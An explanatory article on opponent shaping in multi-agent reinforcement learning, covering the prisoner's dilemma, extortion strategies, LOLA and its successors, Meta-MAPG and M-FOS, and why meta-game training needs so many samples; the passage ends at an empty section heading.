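# Meta-game approaches to opponent shaping and the exponential growth of their sample complexity

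## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the cost of learning from samples

Opponent shaping is a group of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent that uses such a method, the shaper, chooses its behaviour by considering how it will change what another agent learns. That other agent is its co-player, also called its opponent even when the two have interests in common. One approach trains the shaper in a meta-game, a longer game in which each move is the choice of a complete policy and the co-player learns between moves. This training can produce cooperation or exploitation, and it takes a lot of experience. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the experience needed that grows exponentially with the size of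 the underlying game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much work on shaping starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are the usual ones in this literature, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

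Whatever player 2 does, player 1 gains a point by defecting (0 instead of −1, or −2 instead of −3). The same holds for player 2, so two self-interested players get −2 each, when they would have got −1 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Game theorists write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for the lone defector and S for the lone cooperator. By the definition in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), a game is a social dilemma if R exceeds both P and S, if 2R exceeds T + S, and if the players have a reason to defect. The reason can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both, and with the payoffs above each is worth exactly one point. That makes the arithmetic easy. If player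 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q, player 1's expected payoff is

V₁ = −2 − p + 2q.

Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.

### Repetition, tit-for-tat and extortion

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. If they know which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that cooperative solutions become feasible when the players cannot anticipate the end. Researchers often restrict themselves to memory-one strategies, which react only to the previous round. Such a strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

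The best-known memory-one strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies submitted by theorists, as recounted in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, attribute its popularity to several properties, namely that defectors cannot exploit it for long, it does well with other conditional cooperators, and it is simple enough for a partner to see that cooperating is the best reply. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round, and two unconditional defectors average −2.

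Tit-for-tat treats both sides equally. For a long time nobody suspected that a strategy of the same simple kind could enforce an unequal split, until Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a class of them. They call these strategies zero-determinant, after a determinant in the payoff formula that the strategy sets to zero. The effect is that player X alone fixes a linear relation between the two long-run average payoffs, whatever player Y does. In the extortionate version, with the payoffs used here, the relation is

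s_X + 2 = χ(s_Y + 2),

where s_X and s_Y are the averages and χ is the extortion factor. X's gain over mutual defection is always χ times Y's gain. With χ = 1 the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

One strategy that enforces χ = 3 cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after X cooperated alone, 0.5 after X defected alone, and never after mutual defection. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in five rounds out of seven, so X averages −5/7 (about −0.71) and Y averages −11/7 (about −1.57). Y would prefer the −1 of mutual cooperation, but X's strategy doesn't allow Y to average that much, and full cooperation is still Y's best reply. A player who adjusts its strategy to raise its own score will therefore drift toward full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated such a player against an extortioner with χ = 5, and in every run the player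 ended up at the point where the extortioner earns the maximum.

They also saw that if Y understands that X might change strategy, Y can hold out for a better split by refusing to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores. There is little point in holding out against a program that won't change its strategy, and experiments with people fit this reasoning fairly well. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, human subjects played against computer strategies, and extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the session was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a machine.

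### Policies, returns and gradients

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Tit-for-tat is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. In larger games, the policy is usually a neural network. The numbers that define a policy are its parameters, written θ.

The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.96, endless mutual cooperation has a return of −25. Multiplying by 1 − γ converts this to a per-round figure, −1, which is easier to read.

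The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and following the policy afterwards. Their difference is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes as the benefit of picking a once, relative to following the policy throughout. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 0.5 in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If player 1's value is −1.5 and the action values are −2 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, then cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 and defecting has an advantage of +0.5.

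A policy gradient method changes the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return:

∇V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took at time t, and E is the average over episodes. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. An agent can seldom compute the average E, so it plays a number of episodes and uses their mean. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central difficulty is that the gradient is easy to write down but hard to estimate with low variance. Subtracting V in the advantage removes some of the noise. Even so, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used batches of 4,000 episodes for its policy gradient experiments.

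### Why naive learners end in mutual defection

A naive learner improves its own return while treating every other agent as a fixed part of the environment. With two players, and α for the size of the step, player 1's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁,

and player 2 makes the mirror-image update at the same time. Each derivative holds the other player's parameters still. In reality they are about to move, and where they move depends partly on what the learner does.

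In a single round with V₁ = −2 − p + 2q, the derivative of V₁ with respect to p is −1 whatever the value of q, so player 1 learns to lower p. Player 1 would gain from a higher q, but the term 2q drops out of the derivative because player 2 controls q. The same holds for player 2 by symmetry, so both players' probabilities of cooperating fall to zero.

Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because the co-player can reward it. Suppose the co-player responds only to the learner's last move, and its probability of cooperating is Δ higher after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2Δ in the next round, which is worth 2γΔ after discounting. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if Δ exceeds 1/(2γ), or about 0.52 at γ = 0.96. Tit-for-tat has Δ = 1, well above this threshold. A policy with random starting parameters seldom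 reaches it, since its Δ is as likely to be negative as positive. The early updates therefore usually push both players towards defection, although some starting points avoid this. Once both players defect in every state, Δ is zero and cooperating only lowers the learner's payoff.

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 training runs with pairs of naive learners at γ = 0.96. The average payoff was −1.98 per round, almost exactly that of permanent defection, whether the learners had exact gradients or estimated them from play. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) points out that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium with a higher payoff for both players. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that even in the memory-one game, permanent defection can be the stronger attractor for learning. Foerster and colleagues proposed the earliest remedy, which was to differentiate through the co-player's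 next update instead of ignoring it.

### The Coin Game

The iterated prisoner's dilemma has only two actions and five states, so researchers who want a harder test often use the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced under the name Coins. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses points. The players do best overall if each leaves the other's coins alone, but each has an incentive to take them.

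Details vary between papers. The original board was 5×5, but *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a 3×3 board, and in the version in the software library *JaxMARL* (2023) the edges wrap around. The size of the penalty matters more for interpreting results. It is 2 points in all of these versions and in *VS-Bench* (2025), which uses the game to test vision-language models, but *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) sets it at 3. With a penalty of 2, two players who grab every coin they can average zero, because each gains 1 per coin collected and loses 2 for every second coin the other collects. With a penalty of 3, each player loses an average of half a point per coin it collects by the same behaviour, so raw scores from the two versions are not comparable.

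Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 pairs of selfish, naive learners, which converged on picking up coins of all colours and scored about 2 points per player in test games. Pairs they trained on the sum of both players' rewards scored 68.

Cooperation in the Coin Game is a pattern of movement over many turns, and an agent has to learn to reach coins before it can learn whose coins to leave, as *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) observes. There is also no formula for the return of two neural networks on a grid, so the agents have to play the game to estimate it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues could calculate the value of any pair of policies exactly, without sampling, so we can learn little from their results in that game about how much play a shaper would need if it had to learn from experience.

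### Samples, computation and time

The sample complexity of a method is the amount of interaction it needs to be close to optimal with high probability. A sample may be one move or one whole episode, depending on the paper. Theorists usually state the result as a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, after N samples, the learned policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. N depends on the chosen tolerance ε, the chosen failure probability δ, and the size of the problem.

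The simplest case is estimating the average of a quantity between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent samples are enough to get within ε of the average with probability at least 1 − δ. For a probability of 95%, 185 samples are enough to get within 0.1, and 18,445 are enough to get within 0.01. Raising the probability adds far fewer samples than tightening the tolerance does. At a tolerance of 0.1, going from 95% to 99.5% raises the bound only from 185 to 300. These are upper bounds, so fewer samples may be enough.

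A learning method uses samples, computation (the number of arithmetic operations) and wall-clock time (how long the experimenter waits). Running 4,000 episodes in parallel may take hardly longer than running one, but it still uses 4,000 episodes, which matters if the co-player is a person or a machine outside the laboratory. Calculating exact values uses no samples but can take a lot of computation. Counting training steps can also mislead. Aghajohari and colleagues compared LOQA with an earlier method, POLA, by wall-clock time because a single POLA step contains many inner optimisation steps. A shaper needs many samples because it has to watch its co-player learn. If the co-player averages 4,000 episodes for each update, a hundred updates take 400,000 episodes.

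The difficulty of learning from samples depends on how the number of samples required grows with the size of the problem, n. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n³, while exponential growth has n in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ.

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion |

Doubling n multiplies the middle column by eight and squares the last. The exponential can be the smaller of the two for small problems, so an experiment on tiny games may not reveal how quickly it grows.

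The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of probabilities that define each one. A memory-one policy in the iterated prisoner's dilemma has five probabilities. If each can take eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), there are 11⁵ = 161,051 policies. A shaper that has to track both its own policy and its co-player's faces 11¹⁰ combinations, about 26 billion, even in a game with two actions.

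## From one anticipated learning step to several, 2018 to 2022

Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) as a remedy. A LOLA agent changes its policy to do better against the policy its co-player will have after the co-player's next update, and accounts for the effect of its own behaviour on that update.

### The LOLA update

A LOLA agent starts by imagining a naive learning step by its co-player:

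Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

Here η is the co-player's assumed step size, which later papers call the look-ahead rate. The agent then tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion (a straight-line approximation) gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

The added term is the co-player's movement multiplied by what the shaper gains from that movement. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the shaper can differentiate it. Foerster and colleagues held the other factor, ∂V₁/∂θ₂, constant while doing so, which leads to the update

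θ₁ ← θ₁ + α · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + αη · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

This is the naive update plus a final term. The second derivative in that term measures how a change in the shaper's policy alters the direction in which the co-player learns.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the last term is zero because the shaper's actions do not change the co-player's gradient of −1. A LOLA agent therefore learns to defect, just as a naive learner does. Shaping requires a later round in which the shaper can respond.

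Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q in one round. In the next round, the shaper cooperates with probability a if the co-player cooperated and with probability b if it defected. Leaving out everything that these three probabilities don't affect, the returns are

V₁ = 2q − γ(b + (a − b)q),
V₂ = −q + 2γ(b + (a − b)q).

A naive shaper lowers both a and b, because cooperating in the second round only reduces its score. But the derivative of V₂ with respect to q is now −1 + 2γ(a − b), so raising a or lowering b makes cooperation more attractive to the co-player. The shaper benefits from a higher q, so the last term of the LOLA update pushes a up and b down, which moves the shaper towards tit-for-tat.

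Whether a rises depends on η. If a, b and q are all 0.5, the naive term pushes a down with strength 0.5γ and the shaping term pushes it up with strength 4γη, so a rises only if η is greater than 1/8. An agent that assumes its co-player learns very slowly has little reason to influence it.

### Results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of LOLA agents with exact derivatives and classed 81% of their play as tit-for-tat. The agents averaged −1.06 per round, compared with −1.98 for naive learners. The tit-for-tat percentage is a loose measure, since naive learners scored 20.8% on it while defecting almost all the time. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the derivatives from play, their average fell to −1.17 and their tit-for-tat percentage to 66.4%.

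They also paired different kinds of learners, again with exact derivatives. In the table below, second-order LOLA treats its co-player as a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

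A naive learner does better by switching to LOLA, whether its co-player is a naive learner or a LOLA agent. A LOLA agent facing another LOLA agent does worse by switching to the second-order version. Foerster and colleagues took this as early evidence against an arms race towards ever higher orders. But they had tested only gradient-based rivals, and M-FOS, a method Lu and colleagues trained in the meta-game, later exploited LOLA.

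### Three faults

Lu and colleagues criticise LOLA and its relatives on three grounds. The first is that these methods are short-sighted. LOLA accounts for only one update by a co-player that may make hundreds, and a policy that produces a favourable next update may not produce a favourable result after a hundred.

LOLA also assumes that its co-player is a naive learner. This is false when two LOLA agents train together, because each is trying to shape the other's learning.

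Finally, LOLA needs information that is hard to get. Its update uses the co-player's parameters and a second derivative of the co-player's return. An agent can estimate that derivative from play with the formula

∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r₂,ₜ · (Σₗ≤ₜ ∇ log π₁(l)) · (Σₗ≤ₜ ∇ log π₂(l)) ],

where r₂,ₜ is the co-player's reward at time t and π₁(l) and π₂(l) are the probabilities of the two players' actions at time l. The estimate is correct on average, but it multiplies two noisy sums that get longer as the episode goes on, so its variance is high.

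If the shaper can't see the co-player's parameters, it can fit a model to the co-player's actions and use that model's parameters instead. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when the agents could see the co-player's true parameters, but only about 60% were when they had to infer them. Part of the difficulty is that neural networks with different parameters can behave identically, so the shaper can't recover the true parameters from actions alone.

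### SOS, COLA and POLA

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) showed that LOLA can lead both players away from a good outcome. In the paper's tandem game, two cyclists face opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y, trying to minimize their respective losses, (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners can settle wherever x + y = 1, with an average loss of zero. Two LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1 settle at x + y = 4/3, where the average loss is 4/9. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to give way, which the paper calls arrogance.

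Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. The number shrinks when the shaping term points too strongly against a more stable update, and near points where neither player's gradient favours a change. With small enough steps, SOS provably converges to stable points when it starts near them. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it found tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did.

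Higher-order agents are one attempt to correct the false assumption about the co-player. A third-order agent expects a second-order co-player, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that the updates need not converge as the order increases. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the size of the update roughly doubles with each additional order.

COLA (Consistent LOLA) instead trains two neural networks, one for each player, to output parameter updates, with each update as close as possible to the correct one given the other player's. This needs only second derivatives, whereas each higher order of LOLA requires derivatives one order higher. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma with a look-ahead rate of 1, COLA agents played a noisy version of tit-for-tat and earned nearly the payoff of full cooperation. At a rate of 0.03, every algorithm that Willi and colleagues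 tried ended in mutual defection, which fits the arithmetic above. They also proved that consistent updates can still lead agents away from stable points, so the false assumption can't be the whole explanation for arrogance.

LOLA's results also depend on how the policy is parameterized. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues applied a reversible linear transformation to the five parameters of a memory-one policy. The agents could still represent all the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. With neural network policies, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection.

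Their method, POLA, looks for the policy that maximises its return after the co-player's update, minus a penalty for changing behaviour, whereas LOLA in effect penalises changes in the parameters. With POLA, two parameter settings that produce the same behaviour therefore lead to the same new behaviour, provided the best update is unique. Computing that update exactly is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with many smaller gradient steps. With neural networks, POLA learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA.

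SOS, COLA and POLA all still look ahead to a single update by the co-player and differentiate through it.

### Meta-PG

The first attempts to look further ahead came from meta-learning, or learning to learn. One common method is to search for initial parameters from which a few ordinary gradient steps lead to a good policy.

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) applied meta-learning to opponents that change over time. Its method, usually called Meta-PG, treats each version of the opponent as a separate task and minimises the total loss over a chain of tasks. For each pair of consecutive tasks, the agent plays some episodes against the current opponent, updates its policy on them, and then faces the next opponent.

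The chain of tasks can be long, but the gradient passes through only one step of it. Al-Shedivat and colleagues restarted the agent from the same initial parameters for every pair of tasks because they found that optimising through successive updates was unstable and often diverged.

Meta-PG also doesn't shape its opponents. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the opponents in Meta-PG's experiments had trained by self-play beforehand. The agent met successive saved versions of them, so nothing it did could affect what they learned.

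### Meta-MAPG

Kim and colleagues let the co-player learn from its games with the shaper, and they let both players continue from their latest policies instead of restarting. Write θ₁(t) and θ₂(t) for the two players' parameters after t updates. Their method, Meta-MAPG, chooses θ₁(0) to maximise

E[ V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + V₁(θ₁(2), θ₂(2)) + … + V₁(θ₁(T), θ₂(T)) ],

where both players make naive updates, with step sizes α₁ and α₂.

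E averages over the co-player's possible starting policies and the randomness of play. The shaper chooses only its initial policy and then follows its own gradient like any naive learner, so all its influence must come from that initial policy.

To improve θ₁(0), the shaper needs to know how a small change in it affects both players' later parameters. Let A(t) be the derivative of θ₁(t) with respect to θ₁(0), and B(t) the derivative of θ₂(t) with respect to θ₁(0). At the start, A is the identity matrix and B is zero. Each update then gives

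A(t+1) = A(t) + α₁ · [ ∂²V₁/∂θ₁² · A(t) + ∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂ · B(t) ],
B(t+1) = B(t) + α₂ · [ ∂²V₂/∂θ₂∂θ₁ · A(t) + ∂²V₂/∂θ₂² · B(t) ].

After one update, B is α₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₂∂θ₁, the second derivative in LOLA multiplied by a step size. After T updates, A and B come from a product of T matrices, each containing second derivatives. Unlike in higher-order LOLA, the derivatives stay second-order as T grows, but the number of matrices in the product increases. If every update increased the effect of a small change by 10%, the effect would be about 1.9 times as large after 7 updates and about 13,800 times as large after 100. If every update reduced it by 10%, about 0.003% would remain after 100. An error in one estimated matrix is also multiplied by the other matrices in the product.

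When the agents estimate the gradient from play, it has three parts. The first is the ordinary policy gradient for the first batch of episodes. The second, which Kim and colleagues call own learning, is the effect of the initial policy on the shaper's later policies. The third, peer learning, is the effect of the initial policy on the co-player's later policies. Without the peer-learning part, the formula reduces to Meta-PG.

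A small zero-sum game shows why the peer-learning part matters. The shaper controls x and receives xy, while the opponent controls y and receives −xy. Suppose y starts at 1 and both players make one update with a step size of 0.75. If the shaper starts at x, its return after the update is 0.75 + 0.4375x − 0.75x², which is highest at x ≈ 0.29, where it equals 0.81. Meta-PG does not account for the opponent's reaction, so it keeps raising x until it reaches 4/3, where the return is 0. Kim and colleagues trained both methods on this game with random starting values for the opponent, and Meta-PG's performance got worse during training.

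### How far Meta-MAPG could look ahead

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues ran Meta-MAPG with T = 7. They drew the co-players from a population of 480 starting policies, some inclined to cooperate and some inclined to defect, and kept 40 of these for the final test. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated in the first batch of episodes and then defected more as its co-player tried to cooperate. Agents trained with other methods defected from the start, and their co-players soon did the same. Over the seven updates, Meta-MAPG collected a total reward of 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. (Kim and colleagues used a different payoff scale, so these totals can't be compared with the averages above.)

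The advantage shrank but didn't disappear when the test co-players came from a different population, with totals of 11.12 and 7.60. In a task where two agents jointly control a running robot and share one reward, the peer-learning part made little difference because the co-player was already learning to do what the shaper wanted.

Training Meta-MAPG requires many episodes. A chain of seven updates involves eight successive pairs of policies. With Kim and colleagues' largest batch, 64 episodes per pair, one pass along the chain takes 512 episodes of 150 rounds each, and training needs many passes. Smaller batches generally lowered Meta-MAPG's rewards, because noisier updates make the co-player harder to predict and influence.

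During training, Meta-MAPG also needs the co-player's parameters. A version that inferred them from the co-player's actions did worse than the full method but still better than Meta-PG. The calculation also assumes naive learning throughout the chain of updates. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) describes this as the same kind of inconsistency that LOLA has. If the co-player learns in some other way, the prediction error can grow with every update.

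Lu and colleagues wanted to compare methods over 100 updates, and they report that Meta-MAPG only scales to 7 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They therefore built a substitute called M-MAML (Multiagent Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which has the same objective but uses exact gradients. This is possible because the return of two memory-one policies has a formula:

V₁ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r₁.

Here p₀ holds the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of the first round, P holds the probabilities of moving from one outcome to another, and r₁ holds player 1's four payoffs. A computer can differentiate this formula through 100 updates without playing any rounds. This removes the sampling noise, but it isn't possible in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues didn't test Meta-MAPG in the Coin Game, because earlier work had found that it achieved no significant results even in a simplified version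 with a fully cooperative reward.

M-MAML learned initial policies close to tit-for-tat. Against a naive learner, it averaged −1.25 per round over the 100 updates, and its co-player averaged −1.28. LOLA averaged −1.30 against the same kind of learner, so looking ahead 100 updates instead of one gained only 0.05 per round. A likely reason is that M-MAML optimizes only its starting policy and then has to follow its naive gradient, even when a different policy would steer the co-player better. M-FOS instead lets the shaper choose a new policy after every update.

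## The meta-game: choosing a policy before each of the opponent's updates

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) trains the shaper in the meta-game. Each turn of the meta-game is a complete episode of the inner game, the game the agents play, such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The co-player updates its policy after each episode. For the shaper, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the co-player's learning is part of the environment.

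### The parts of the meta-game

Let θ₁(t) and θ₂(t) be the policies that the shaper and the co-player use in episode t. Lu and colleagues define the meta-game as follows.

| Part | Definition | In the iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-state | Both policies from the last episode, θ₁(t) and θ₂(t) | Ten probabilities of cooperating |
| Observation | What the shaper can see of the meta-state | All ten probabilities |
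| Meta-action | The shaper's next policy, θ₁(t+1) | Five probabilities |
| Transition | The co-player's update from θ₂(t) to θ₂(t+1) | One gradient step |
| Meta-reward | The shaper's return in the next episode | V₁(θ₁(t+1), θ₂(t+1)) |

The rule that picks the meta-action is the meta-policy, usually a neural network. Lu and colleagues train it to maximise

J = E[ V₁(θ₁(0), θ₂(0)) + V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + … + V₁(θ₁(T), θ₂(T)) ].

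This is nearly the sum that Meta-MAPG maximises, but by default M-FOS starts from a random θ₁(0) and chooses every later policy freely.

The transition contains the co-player's learning rule. A naive learner follows the gradient of V₂(θ₁(t), θ₂(t)), so the shaper influences the update through θ₁(t).

The shaper doesn't need to be given this update rule, because it can observe the results of many updates. It picks θ₁(t+1) before it sees the result of the latest update, so it also has to learn to anticipate that update. If the co-player estimates its gradient from play, the update is partly random.

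The two policies are enough to predict the next update only if it depends on nothing else. This is true of the co-players that Lu and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, but not of their naive learner in the Coin Game, which used Adam, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients. To predict the next update of a co-player that uses Adam, a shaper would need to know these averages as well as both policies.

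In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues used two discount factors, 0.96 between rounds of the inner game and 0.99 between learning steps, with 100 learning steps in a meta-episode. At 0.99, the return from the hundredth episode still counts about 37% as much as the return from the first.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a learner cooperates with the same probability p in every round. After each episode, it moves p by 0.1 in the direction that raises its long-run average payoff, keeping p between 0 and 1. The shaper chooses between tit-for-tat and constant defection.

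Against this learner, tit-for-tat also cooperates with probability p. By the payoff formula for the prisoner's dilemma, the learner and the shaper then each average −2 − p + 2p = p − 2. This payoff rises with p, so the learner increases p. Against constant defection, the learner averages −2 − p, so it decreases p. The shaper then averages 2p − 2.

Defection therefore always gives the shaper at least as much reward as cooperation in the current episode, but it makes the learner less cooperative in the next. Three plans for ten learning steps, each starting from p = 0.2, give the following results.

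| Plan | p in each episode | Shaper's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.2, 0.1, then 0 | −19.4 |
| Always play tit-for-tat | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 | −13.6 |
| Tit-for-tat seven times, then defect three times | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | −11.7 |

No other sequence of these two policies does better than the third plan. If a plan has defection just before tit-for-tat, those two episodes earn (2p − 2) + (p − 0.1 − 2) = 3p − 4.1. Swapping them earns (p − 2) + (2(p + 0.1) − 2) = 3p − 3.8, which is 0.3 more, and leaves p at the same final value. (The limits at 0 and 1 complicate this argument but don't change the answer.) All the tit-for-tat should therefore come first, and the shaper only has to decide when to switch. Switching after six steps gives −12.1, after seven −11.7 and after eight −11.8.

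A shaper that considers only the current episode always defects. One that looks ahead a single update, as LOLA does, compares its payoffs after that update, which are p − 1.9 with tit-for-tat and 2p − 2.2 with defection. It prefers tit-for-tat only while p is below 0.3, so it starts exploiting the learner too early for p to get past 0.4. Its total payoff is −16.0 if it defects whenever the two options are tied and −15.1 if it plays tit-for-tat.

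Over a much longer run, saving defection for the end would matter less. The shaper's best strategy with these two policies would be to raise p to 1 and then alternate between defecting at p = 1 and playing tit-for-tat at p = 0.9, for an average of −0.55 per episode. M-FOS learned a similar strategy against a naive learner. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection.

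In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the sequence of policies matters. Their agent, DUOS, has a learned rule for changing its policy after each match of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. After 50 matches, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. When the runs were repeated with DUOS playing its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. As in the example, the final policy scored well only because earlier policies had led the learner to cooperate.

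### Training without derivatives

In the example, we could find the best plan by hand because we knew the learner's rule. M-FOS has to find a good meta-policy by trial and error:

1. Give both agents random starting policies.
2. Play an episode of the inner game, or a batch of episodes.
3. Let the co-player update its policy with its own algorithm, and let the meta-policy choose the shaper's next policy.
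4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the meta-episode ends.
5. Update the meta-policy to raise the total return, and go back to step 1.

The meta-policy's parameters stay fixed throughout a meta-episode, while the co-player updates its parameters after every episode. The shaper can still adapt to the co-player during a meta-episode because the meta-policy's input changes.

Step 5 doesn't require a derivative through the co-player's learning. Write μ for the meta-policy and ω for its parameters. The probability of a particular meta-episode is the probability of the starting policies multiplied, for each step, by

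μ(θ₁(t+1) | θ₁(t), θ₂(t)) · P(θ₂(t+1) | θ₁(t), θ₂(t)).

The first factor is the shaper's choice and the second is the co-player's update. A policy gradient uses the derivative of the logarithm of this probability with respect to ω. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and ω appears only in the terms that contain μ. The co-player's update drops out, leaving

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(t) ∇ log μ(θ₁(t+1) | θ₁(t), θ₂(t)) ],

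where A(t) is the advantage of the chosen policy over the meta-policy's average choice, counting all later episodes. The co-player's learning still affects the result, but only through the returns that go into A(t). The shaper can therefore train against a co-player whose learning rule is unknown or has no derivative at all. The co-player can even be another M-FOS agent, and the shaper then needs no derivative of a derivative to account for it.

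Lee and colleagues trained DUOS with the same kind of gradient as above because derivatives through a long stretch of learning can explode, and a second learner makes this worse.

Lu and colleagues used two general-purpose optimisers, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and a genetic algorithm. PPO is a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The genetic algorithm tries 2,048 randomly altered copies of the meta-policy, keeps the best and alters it again. For each pairing in the prisoner's dilemma, they reported the better of the two results.

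However, the shaper gets much less information from each experience. A derivative shows which small change in policy would steer the co-player in the right direction, whereas a model-free shaper has to try policies and observe how the co-player has changed several updates later. With PPO, the batch size in the prisoner's dilemma was 4,096. A batch of 4,096 meta-episodes, each with 100 learning steps, involves 409,600 pairs of policies. In a game with no formula for the return, the agents would have to play at least one episode for every pair.

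Step 1 is also a strong requirement. The shaper must be able to return its co-player to an untrained state thousands of times, though it doesn't need to look inside the co-player. This is easy in a simulation but impossible with a particular person or a system already in use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* lists a related unsolved problem: how to train such a shaper where practice itself is dangerous, as with self-driving cars. If the shaper practises on simulated co-players instead, its meta-policy will suit the learning rules in the simulation. When Lu and colleagues presented the method, their open questions included whether the meta-policy would also work against different opponents.

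### Reading policies or reading play

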